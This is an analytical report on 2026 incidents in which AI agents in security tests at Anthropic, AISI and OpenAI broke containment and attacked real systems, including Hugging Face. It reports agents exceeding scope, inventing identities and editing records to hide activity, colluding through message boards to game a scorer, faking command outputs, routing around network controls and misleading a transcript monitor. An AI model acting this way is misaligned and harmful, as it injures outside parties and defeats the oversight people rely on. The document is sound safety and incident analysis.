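The most useful evidence comes from resampling, which applies the counterfactual test to a model's conduct. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something the model would read, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems, so the tested model could not harm anyone. A grading model then judged whether the tested model had still taken the harmful step.

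| Model and point in the run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Technical signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%; went ahead in about 45%, as before |
| | One line stating flatly that the system was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
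| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder that only named systems were in scope | 90% stopped at once; 40% stopped if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Research model, where it had originally stopped | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| | An invented company in place of the real one | None stopped |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | All stopped |
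| Research model, after losing its target | A way to end the task without penalty | All gave up within four turns |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% acted against it |
| | A record showing a long-established business | 67% acted against it |
| | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% acted against it, nearly all by reading only |
| | A firm note in the instructions prohibiting access | None acted against it |

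Mythos 5 became far more willing to write that its target might be real, but this had no clear effect on what it did. If it had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, doubt about the simulation should have made attacks rarer. A defender of the July account can reply that "might be real" is a hedge, and that the model stopped when the evidence was conclusive. This is fair, and it shows that the distinction between real and simulated mattered to the model. But the model apparently had to be almost certain of doing harm before it would stop, whereas a careful person would want to be almost certain that malicious software was harmless before publishing it.

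The scope reminder's 90 per cent result is less encouraging than it looks, because a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's view in July that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. The reminders are not an exact test of that view, though, because they interrupted a plan already under way, and limits stated at the start might have prevented the plan from forming.

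Resampling removed one of the main reasons for optimism in July, which was that the research model had stopped by itself in the original run. It did so again in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have gone on indefinitely.

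The research model had also tried to find out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. The model attacked strangers when it had no way to end its task, but gave up readily when it had an exit option. The early Opus 4.6 model's eight failed attempts to quit also suggest that it would have stopped if it could. In both cases, people had built a test that gave the model no working way to stop.

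Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on what it was told it was permitted to do rather than on whether the target was real. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it was authorised, in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. Yet when Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had, so it could evidently reach the right answer when asked. A written prohibition would have been a simple and effective remedy for this model.

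All of these replays start partway through a run, so the model may partly be continuing bad behaviour already in its transcript. Anthropic also relied on AI graders whose judgements it could not fully check. It is more confident in the differences between versions than in any single rate, and those differences matter more for the question of causes.

### Simulated repeats

To test models from the beginning of a task, Anthropic had an AI auditor create a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. The only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These results are evidence that an explicit scope does not reliably restrain a model that cannot complete its task within it.

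The rates do not predict how often models would misbehave in real work, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task. The models that did harm also wrote in their traces that some or all of the situation was fake, which was correct. In 24 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Some of the auditor's text may have revealed that the situation was fake, in which case the models' conclusion was justified.

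The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than several others. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 per cent, and the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21 and 22 per cent. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs, so a fairly low rate in simulation is limited reassurance.

In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59 per cent of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models will therefore attempt this without being told to hack anything, although they may do so only when the task is impossible within the boundary.

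### The same model with the internet open on purpose

AISI's tests are a useful comparison because AISI intended the agents to have internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

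In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

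AISI's own choices contributed. It had given agents internet access to download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outside people alone. Its general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, and staff ended the runs within about an hour, but it had no monitor on the test itself. Some prompts were also faulty, but AISI concluded that this did "not fully explain" the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions also went beyond their task.

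These runs weaken the July explanation. The connection was deliberately open, and AISI does not list false information about internet access among the causes, yet the same model still acted against outsiders. A different model given the same challenges mostly did not, which suggests that the set-up alone did not cause the behaviour.

The comparison between models needs some caution because the nine runs were not all independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also does not claim to know what the agents believed. Its technical report, as quoted by the blogger Willison, says it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

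### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure at his company, Bloomberg reported from a conference in London in early November. He said that the isolation controls were not set up as intended for these tests because of a misunderstanding, and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Several developers therefore depended on one supplier to keep their tests contained, and such dependence can spread a common-cause failure between companies.

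Lahav called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said that Irregular had made it the same day. If it was that easy, it is harder to understand why nobody made it earlier. The January incident took place in the same test environment as the others and involved the same way out that the research model later used, so the weakness had existed for about half a year. Time pressure may explain why somebody set a control wrongly, but it explains less convincingly why two companies kept running the tests for months without confirming that they were sealed.

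His account is also hard to check because he has disclosed few technical details. His 11,000-word post in August left them out. Like "user error" at Amazon, "human error" identifies the mistake but not who should have caught it.

Most of the evidence about the models comes from Anthropic, which built them. The September findings are more credible because they are unfavourable to the company, though they also support its position that newer training is working and that the industry should slow down. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that report covered the company's use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*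 METR has not yet published its findings on the incidents, so nobody outside Anthropic has publicly tested the reassessment with comparable access.

### Which claims survive

Anthropic still believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and there is little reason to doubt this, because the models used a connection that was already open. The claim does assume that isolation would have held, and OpenAI's incident shows that a capable model can sometimes break it. Isolation is also less useful when testers want internet access. Lahav and AISI both argue that some hacking skills may be best tested with controlled access to realistic online environments, and the model's conduct matters more in such tests.

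July's further claim, that the failure was mainly operational, no longer holds for all the incidents. It fits the early Opus 4.6 model best, since that model kept trying to quit, though it too barely considered whom it might be harming. It fits Mythos 5 worst. On the evidence so far, Mythos 5 overreached by carrying on with its task despite many signs that it had reached real systems. Even the false identities in AISI's test served the agent's assigned task, so they are evidence of deception but not of scheming.

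The conduct also matters because it can weaken a safeguard that people add later. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the trace had led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the trace, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Other controls, including the filters on Anthropic's public products, would have done better, so this result supports choosing monitors carefully rather than abandoning them.

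Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's conduct, but it found a decision that probably contributed. It trained one version of the model with exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting that, and another version without them. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the range the company considered normal. Anthropic later took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it with a wider set of these exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

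Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake, made with imperfect information. The model's misbehaviour therefore also resulted partly from a human decision, separate from the failure to close a connection. Irregular's one-day repair stopped the model from reaching the internet in those tests, but did not change how the same model behaved at AISI, where the connection was supposed to be open.

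## How missed warnings and weak controls combined in the Hugging Face intrusion

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the open connection through which Anthropic's models reached real systems. OpenAI's staff had more warning. In the six or seven weeks before the company's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, different groups of staff saw agents leaving messages for one another, reaching the internet and taking control of an internal service. Each group dealt with what it could see, and the tests continued.

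The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain its public products. It relied instead on a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted for its research work. This service had its own internet connection, and many agents shared one login to it. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but it had given them all access to this service, through which they could reach both.

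### Six chances to stop it

The sequence below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a summary the company published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Missing or weak control | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board on the package service, and agents reaching the internet | Clear rules on whom to tell and who could stop a run | None reported |
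| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents using the service as a message board and a route into the network | Separation between the agents and the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the service; their leaders did not know about the message board | A way to pass on what the June responders had learned | Rebuild the service and block the known routes |
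| 7 July | As above | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning; a second barrier to the internet | Restart the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring detected an attack from an unknown source | Possibly, alerts that reached staff at weekends | Hugging Face cut off the attackers |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials; staff linked it to Hugging Face a day later | A fast way to stop every test | Stop ExploitGym and tell Hugging Face |

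One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes this knowledge to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI has not reported which team knew, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping the training in which this happened. The agents were also already using Hugging Face. On 26 May, some used login tokens that strangers had left exposed and set up a program on the site to relay their requests. The team may not have seen this activity, and OpenAI found no link between it and the July intrusion.

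The lack of action in May might also have affected the model. The model that later did most of the damage, a research model OpenAI never intended to release, was in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the model's training runs, and that the scoring had rewarded some of them. The company says only that this may have contributed to the model's conduct in July. If it did, the model learned some of that conduct because nobody had closed the route during its training.

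The alert of 27 June was easier to dismiss than it now looks, because a model hacking its assigned target produces much the same signals as one that has gone beyond it. The on-call staff may have applied what signal detection theory calls a strict criterion, treating the alert as a normal part of a hacking test. Pressure to finish the tests could also explain their advice, but OpenAI gave no reason for it, and neither of its accounts contains evidence about such pressure. The similarity of the signals only partly excuses the responders, because they had correctly identified the message board and the route into the network. They apparently missed that agents had gained administrator control of the package service the evening before.

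On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. The next day, responders took it down properly, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the product's maker about the flaw. By 6 July they were running a rebuilt version without the shared login. This was a competent response to a break-in, but its leaders did not realise that agents had been communicating, which OpenAI's own responders had discovered eight days earlier. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, the clearest sign that the agents were cooperating.

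OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same package service, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then bypassed them through the package service. OpenAI had repaired the service's known faults but left the agents connected to it.

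OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning traces for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents described what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the software on the same incident it had learned from to improve its monitoring, so the result probably overstates how well the software would have worked at the time.

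Stopping the test on 27 June would not have been enough on its own to prevent the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and used a different weakness. Staff would also have had to ask why separate agents could communicate, and keep them off the package service until they knew. The restart on 7 July is more clearly a cause, because without it those agents would not have been running. These judgements depend little on hindsight, since responders knew by 27 June that agents had crossed a boundary and by 5 July that agents had taken over a service. Both events would have been serious even if no other company had been harmed.

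Hugging Face had far less warning. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, its AI-based monitoring spotted the attack, which spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a change to its alerts, so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that a weekend alert could previously have gone unanswered, but does not establish that one did in July. Safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered the response. When staff tried to analyse the attack with these models, the filters blocked them as if they were attackers, so they had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

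The agents had by then run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Customers seem to have suffered little harm. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to the challenges the agents were trying to solve.

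OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its role in the intrusion only after its agents had attacked its own research systems. An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

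### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI's summary says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report has almost the same sentence, but with "could" in place of "should". The summary's wording is an admission that the company fell short of a standard, not only that an earlier response was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the "could" version. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the "should" version and expressed disbelief that anyone could see agents messaging each other and not act.

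"Should" fits the evidence better, because people recognised at the time that two of the signals showed agents doing things OpenAI had tried to prevent. The summary also lists weak escalation among the causes. OpenAI has not explained the difference in wording, which may just be careless editing.

### What the independent investigation covered

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent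 soon joined in. The investigators found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group to cheat.

The agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answer to their task through a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

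Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A good exit option might have removed much of the pressure, as it did for Anthropic's research model. OpenAI chose the tasks, although ExploitGym's creators did not intend any to be impossible.

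On the available evidence, overreach describes the agents' behaviour better than scheming does, although this is harder to judge than in Anthropic's incidents. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to pursue access and information for the group, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Wijk and colleagues also found faked command outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, all apparently small trials. But the group was still trying to pass the tests, and when the agents reasoned about tampering, they considered the automatic scorer, not human readers.

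OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had seen affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That statement and the investigators' finding can both be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. If the logs and transcripts are the same, agents had begun to corrupt the record that a later layer of defence would rely on.

The investigation does not explain why people failed to stop the agents. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in late May, and the company's safeguards and response were outside its scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say that they marked any removal important to their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and called for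 the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The comparison is fair, because after the Tempe crash outsiders examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as its software. The only detailed account of the equivalent decisions at OpenAI is the company's own.

### Competing readings

Several commentators concluded that people were at fault and the machines were a distraction. The most widely shared version came from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose article Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises as finding that the incident was chiefly a human failure. Townhall is a conservative opinion site, and its summary may not match the article closely. Some of the claims in it go beyond the evidence:

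| Claim in Townhall's account | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safety restrictions | Correct |
| The 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times | Two models took part in the intrusion, though one did most of it |
| Engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene | On-call staff let a test continue on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI reported no sign that anyone watched the attack on Hugging Face as it happened |
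| They let the test continue to see what the model could do | OpenAI stated no motive |
| The model hoped to find a solution at Hugging Face | OpenAI agrees in part; Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was the more important motive |

The claim about engineers matters most because it would change the failure from a misjudged alert to a decision to let a known attack proceed. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) makes a different mistake by claiming that the systems in such incidents are still under their handlers' control. That is hard to accept when OpenAI needed more than a week to discover that the attackers were its own agents. The column's other point, that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball", is reasonable.

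Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that hostile code will eventually get out, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI put models that were good at hacking in an environment where every agent could reach one shared, networked component. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She adds that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI by making the company look less responsible and its products more powerful.

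This is a good argument about who was responsible, but it doesn't show that the models' conduct made no difference. Higgins (2026) goes that far in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that the agents were not hacking or cheating but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed. The transcripts contradict this. Some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and went on with it, while a few others, with the same path open to them, came across the same message board, wrote that it was wrong and declined to take part.

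One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, took the opposite view and called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The scale of the agents' cooperation supports this concern. The incident is weaker evidence about how such models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed much of what normally restrains them. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software of its public product could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, the decision to test without those instructions and software contributed greatly to the agents' conduct, and the explanations based on human decisions and on model behaviour partly overlap.

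The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the intrusion a "normal accident", Perrow's term. The agents combined many small flaws, which fits his theory, but the six weeks of warnings fit Turner's better. OpenAI had weeks to act before the agents gained a foothold at Hugging Face. After that, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain control across several groups of servers, which is too fast for most organisations to work out what is happening.

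### Layers that fail together

OpenAI concluded that companies need several independent controls. Suppose, for example, that an agent can cause harm outside a test only if three defence layers fail together, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 1 time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. If p is the chance that one layer fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is:

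βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the first part is 0.001 and the second about 0.0000007. The layers fail together about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost all the risk comes from the common cause. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

| Share of failures with a common cause (invented) | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
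|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth layer adds a lot of protection if it is independent of the others, but almost none if it shares their weakness. A company in the bottom row would benefit much more from finding and removing the common cause than from adding a layer.

OpenAI's package service was a common cause of failure for two seemingly separate barriers, one between the agents and the internet and the other between one agent and another. Both depended on the service, and both failed when agents found a way to misuse it. The decision to test without production safeguards was another common cause, since it removed the filters, the standing instructions and the automatic reviewers together. Monitoring was also at risk, because on 19 July the agents obtained credentials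 for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, although OpenAI did not report that they had used them to interfere with it.

The model is too simple. It assumes that the shared cause always disables every layer. If it disabled only two of the three, all three would fail together roughly 1 time in 90,000. The model also treats failures as accidents at a fixed rate, which is more realistic for a worn valve than for an agent that looks for the weakest point. Nobody has measured how often a sandbox fails against a capable agent, or what share of failures have a common cause, so the rate of joint failure at a real company could lie anywhere in the table or outside it.

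### Many attempts on one control

A control that almost always holds can still be a poor defence against an agent that keeps trying. In another invented example, each attempt on a control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, and an agent makes 17,600 attempts. For scale, The Decoder reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by its attacker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

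1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^17,600 ≈ 0.83

The control is more likely than not to have failed after about 6,900 attempts. A human attacker might stop long before that, but OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and was running many copies of it at once.

Many of the 17,000 recorded actions took place after the agents had got in, and others had nothing to do with breaking through a barrier, so they cannot be counted as 17,000 attempts on one control. Real attempts are also not independent, which can make the true risk higher or lower than if they were. Agents learned from what had failed and shared their discoveries on the message board, so later attempts had a better chance than earlier ones. But an attempt can only succeed if the control has a flaw that the agent is able to find. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a flaw exists, the risk cannot exceed 10 per cent, however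 many times the agent tries.

The calculation also leaves out human monitoring. If an alert led someone to stop the agent after 500 attempts, the chance of a breach would fall from 83 per cent to about 5 per cent. Without monitoring, engineers would have to make the control about 35 times as strong to get the same result. A prompt human response can therefore make up for a fairly weak control, provided that failed attempts raise an alert and the person who receives it can stop the run. At OpenAI on 27 June, the run continued after the alert arrived.

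The two kinds of failure made each other worse. Because staff responded slowly, the agents had time to find weaknesses in the barrier. The agents' successes then generated more unusual activity, which staff had to interpret without knowing what colleagues had already seen.

### When a trusted control makes people less watchful

A control's good reputation can also weaken the human layer. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the incident. It monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests, where it was relying on the sandbox. OpenAI has not said that confidence in the sandbox was the reason. The reason may instead have been the computing power that monitoring requires, which it is sensible to use first where no other barrier exists.

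The simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests how this can go wrong, because people with other work to do soon stopped checking a routine that had given them no reason to check it. The experiment tested individuals at a screen, and a company decides more deliberately where to put its monitors. But the company has the same difficulty learning from experience, because a flawed sandbox looks exactly like a sound one until an agent finds the flaw.

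Improving a control can make a company less safe if staff become less watchful as a result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sandbox fails in 5 per cent of tests and staff miss 10 per cent of the failures, so escapes go unnoticed in 0.5 per cent of tests. Engineers then improve the sandbox so that it fails in only 1 per cent of tests, but staff come to trust it and miss 80 per cent of the failures. Escapes now go unnoticed in 0.8 per cent of tests. The improvement reduces unnoticed escapes only if staff still catch more than half of the failures.

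A bad sandbox is still worth improving. In the example, the company would do best with both the improved sandbox and the original level of attention, because an escape would then go unnoticed in only 0.1 per cent of tests. But a better control makes attention look like a waste of money, since staff find fewer failures in the same number of hours.

A repair can create the same false confidence. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July because it had fixed the faults it knew about. On 6 July the rebuilt package service had rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Anyone who checked the logs that afternoon would have seen a working control, but agents got past it about a day and a half later.

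## What incident records can say about how common each cause is

OpenAI's decisions and its agents' conduct both contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, but one well-documented case cannot show how common each kind of cause is across accidents. Many people assume that human and organisational failures are far more common causes than machine misbehaviour, and often cite a percentage as evidence.

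### Where the human-error figures come from

The usual estimate in aviation is that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann repeated this figure in 2000 when they presented the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme for coding the causes of air accidents. The figure includes accidents that also had other causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the scheme's four levels of cause as unsafe acts, the conditions that lead to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. One accident can have causes at all four levels, so a high share for human error does not rule out an equally high share for management.

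The figures for road safety are higher. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (Smith, 2013) lists sources for the common claim that human error causes about 90 per cent of crashes. The table combines figures from Robohub's copy of that list with the 1979 figure from Visual Expert and the best-known figure, which NHTSA published in 2015.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of crashes |
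|---|---|---|
| US, 1979 | Driver error contributed | 92.6% |
| UK, 1980 | Driver error, pedestrian error or impairment was the main factor | 95% |
| US, 2001 | A driver's behaviour caused the crash or contributed to it | 99% |
| NHTSA, 2015 | The last failure before the crash was the driver's | 94% |

The 94 per cent figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. In *Critical reasons for crashes investigated in the national motor vehicle crash causation survey*, Singh scaled these up to represent about 2.2 million crashes. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the last event in the causal chain. According to *Statistically Significant*, a history of the figure by the law firm Nelson Law, they assigned about 2 per cent of these reasons to vehicles and 2 per cent to the environment. Of the drivers' errors, 41 per cent were failures to recognise a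 hazard and 33 per cent were bad decisions.

NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). Officials, including Elaine Chao, then the US transport secretary, used it that way anyway. Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* found the 94% figure on NHTSA's own web page about the benefits of automated vehicles. It explained that the figure proves little because people do the driving, so the last act before a crash is usually a person's, even if a badly designed road made the mistake likely. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, wanted NHTSA to remove the line from its materials, and told Streetsblog (2022) that her investigators also examine the vehicle, the road and the regulator.

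The figure can help identify useful safety equipment. If drivers often fail to notice hazards, equipment that detects hazards should prevent crashes, and automatic braking does. But the figure does not show that replacing drivers would prevent 94 per cent of crashes, because, as Smith points out, automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer. NHTSA's method would probably classify the Tempe crash as a driver's failure to recognise a hazard, and it would not record Uber's decisions.

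### What the AI databases count

Two public databases hold most of the records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and human editors review each submission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID in April 2026, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor.

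The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. AISI found no harm from its agents' unsanctioned actions in July 2026, so the OECD would probably class them as hazards, but the AIID could class them as incidents. Because the OECD's definition covers development, use and malfunction, its incident total cannot show whether the developer, the user or the machine was at fault.

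The databases also differ on who was involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into a set of 1,901 incidents, and had to identify again which organisations had provided or deployed each system. In one case, the AIID listed hackers who had exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside the company.

Unlike these databases, the MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks rather than events. Its March 2026 version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. A risk is included because somebody wrote about it, regardless of how often it has happened, if ever. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and such interaction is how the Hugging Face intrusion reached its scale.

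Slattery and colleagues code each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), by whether the outcome was intended, and by whether it arises before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database has applied this scheme automatically to 988 real incidents:

| Field | Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
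| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The database attributes two and a half times as many incidents to AI as to people, the reverse of the road-safety figure. The AI category includes any harm from the system's own decisions or output, so most of these incidents don't involve misbehaviour. Of the 261 incidents under AI safety, failures and limitations, 253 involved a system that lacked the ability or robustness for its task. At most eight of the 988 can therefore belong to the category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, which covers reward hacking as well as scheming.

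Carelessly combining the fields for intent and main cause would give a very different answer. There are 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 incidents of any kind have a human main cause, and eight have one that is neither human nor AI. At least 127 incidents must therefore be recorded as both intentional and caused by AI. At most eight involve an AI's own conflicting goals, so the intention in nearly all of these was presumably a person's. For example, someone may order a fake video, and the coder may record the AI that made it as the main cause.

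The human category is also a poor measure of operator inattention. The database counts 283 incidents of malicious use, mostly fraud and disinformation, which is almost the same number as it attributes to humans. The two groups may not contain the same incidents, but they probably overlap heavily, which would mean that most incidents in the human category involve deliberate misuse rather than inattention. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud rose over the same years, which explains the trend better than a decline in operators' attention would.

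The scheme also makes it hard to record that an accident had several causes. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of their coded risks under "other", which includes risks arising from people and AI together. Under 1 per cent of real incidents fall in that category, although nearly every accident that investigators have studied in depth had both human and AI causes. Journalists usually attribute an accident to one entity, and the coder has to record whichever one they present as the main cause.

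These shares also depend on the coding software. MIT's own tracker covers the same database with different language-model prompts, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classes about half of the incidents as intentional, compared with 42 per cent above. An earlier version of the tracker, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, classed 35 per cent of incidents as high-risk under European law, compared with 26 per cent now. New incidents may account for some of these differences.

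MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on this kind of coding. Two experts classified ten incidents separately and then settled their differences. All eight language models in the trial matched the agreed answers on causes better than the experts had matched each other. The result is encouraging about consistency, though the sample is very small. It doesn't show that the labels are true, because the experts and models read the same reports and had to choose one category each time.

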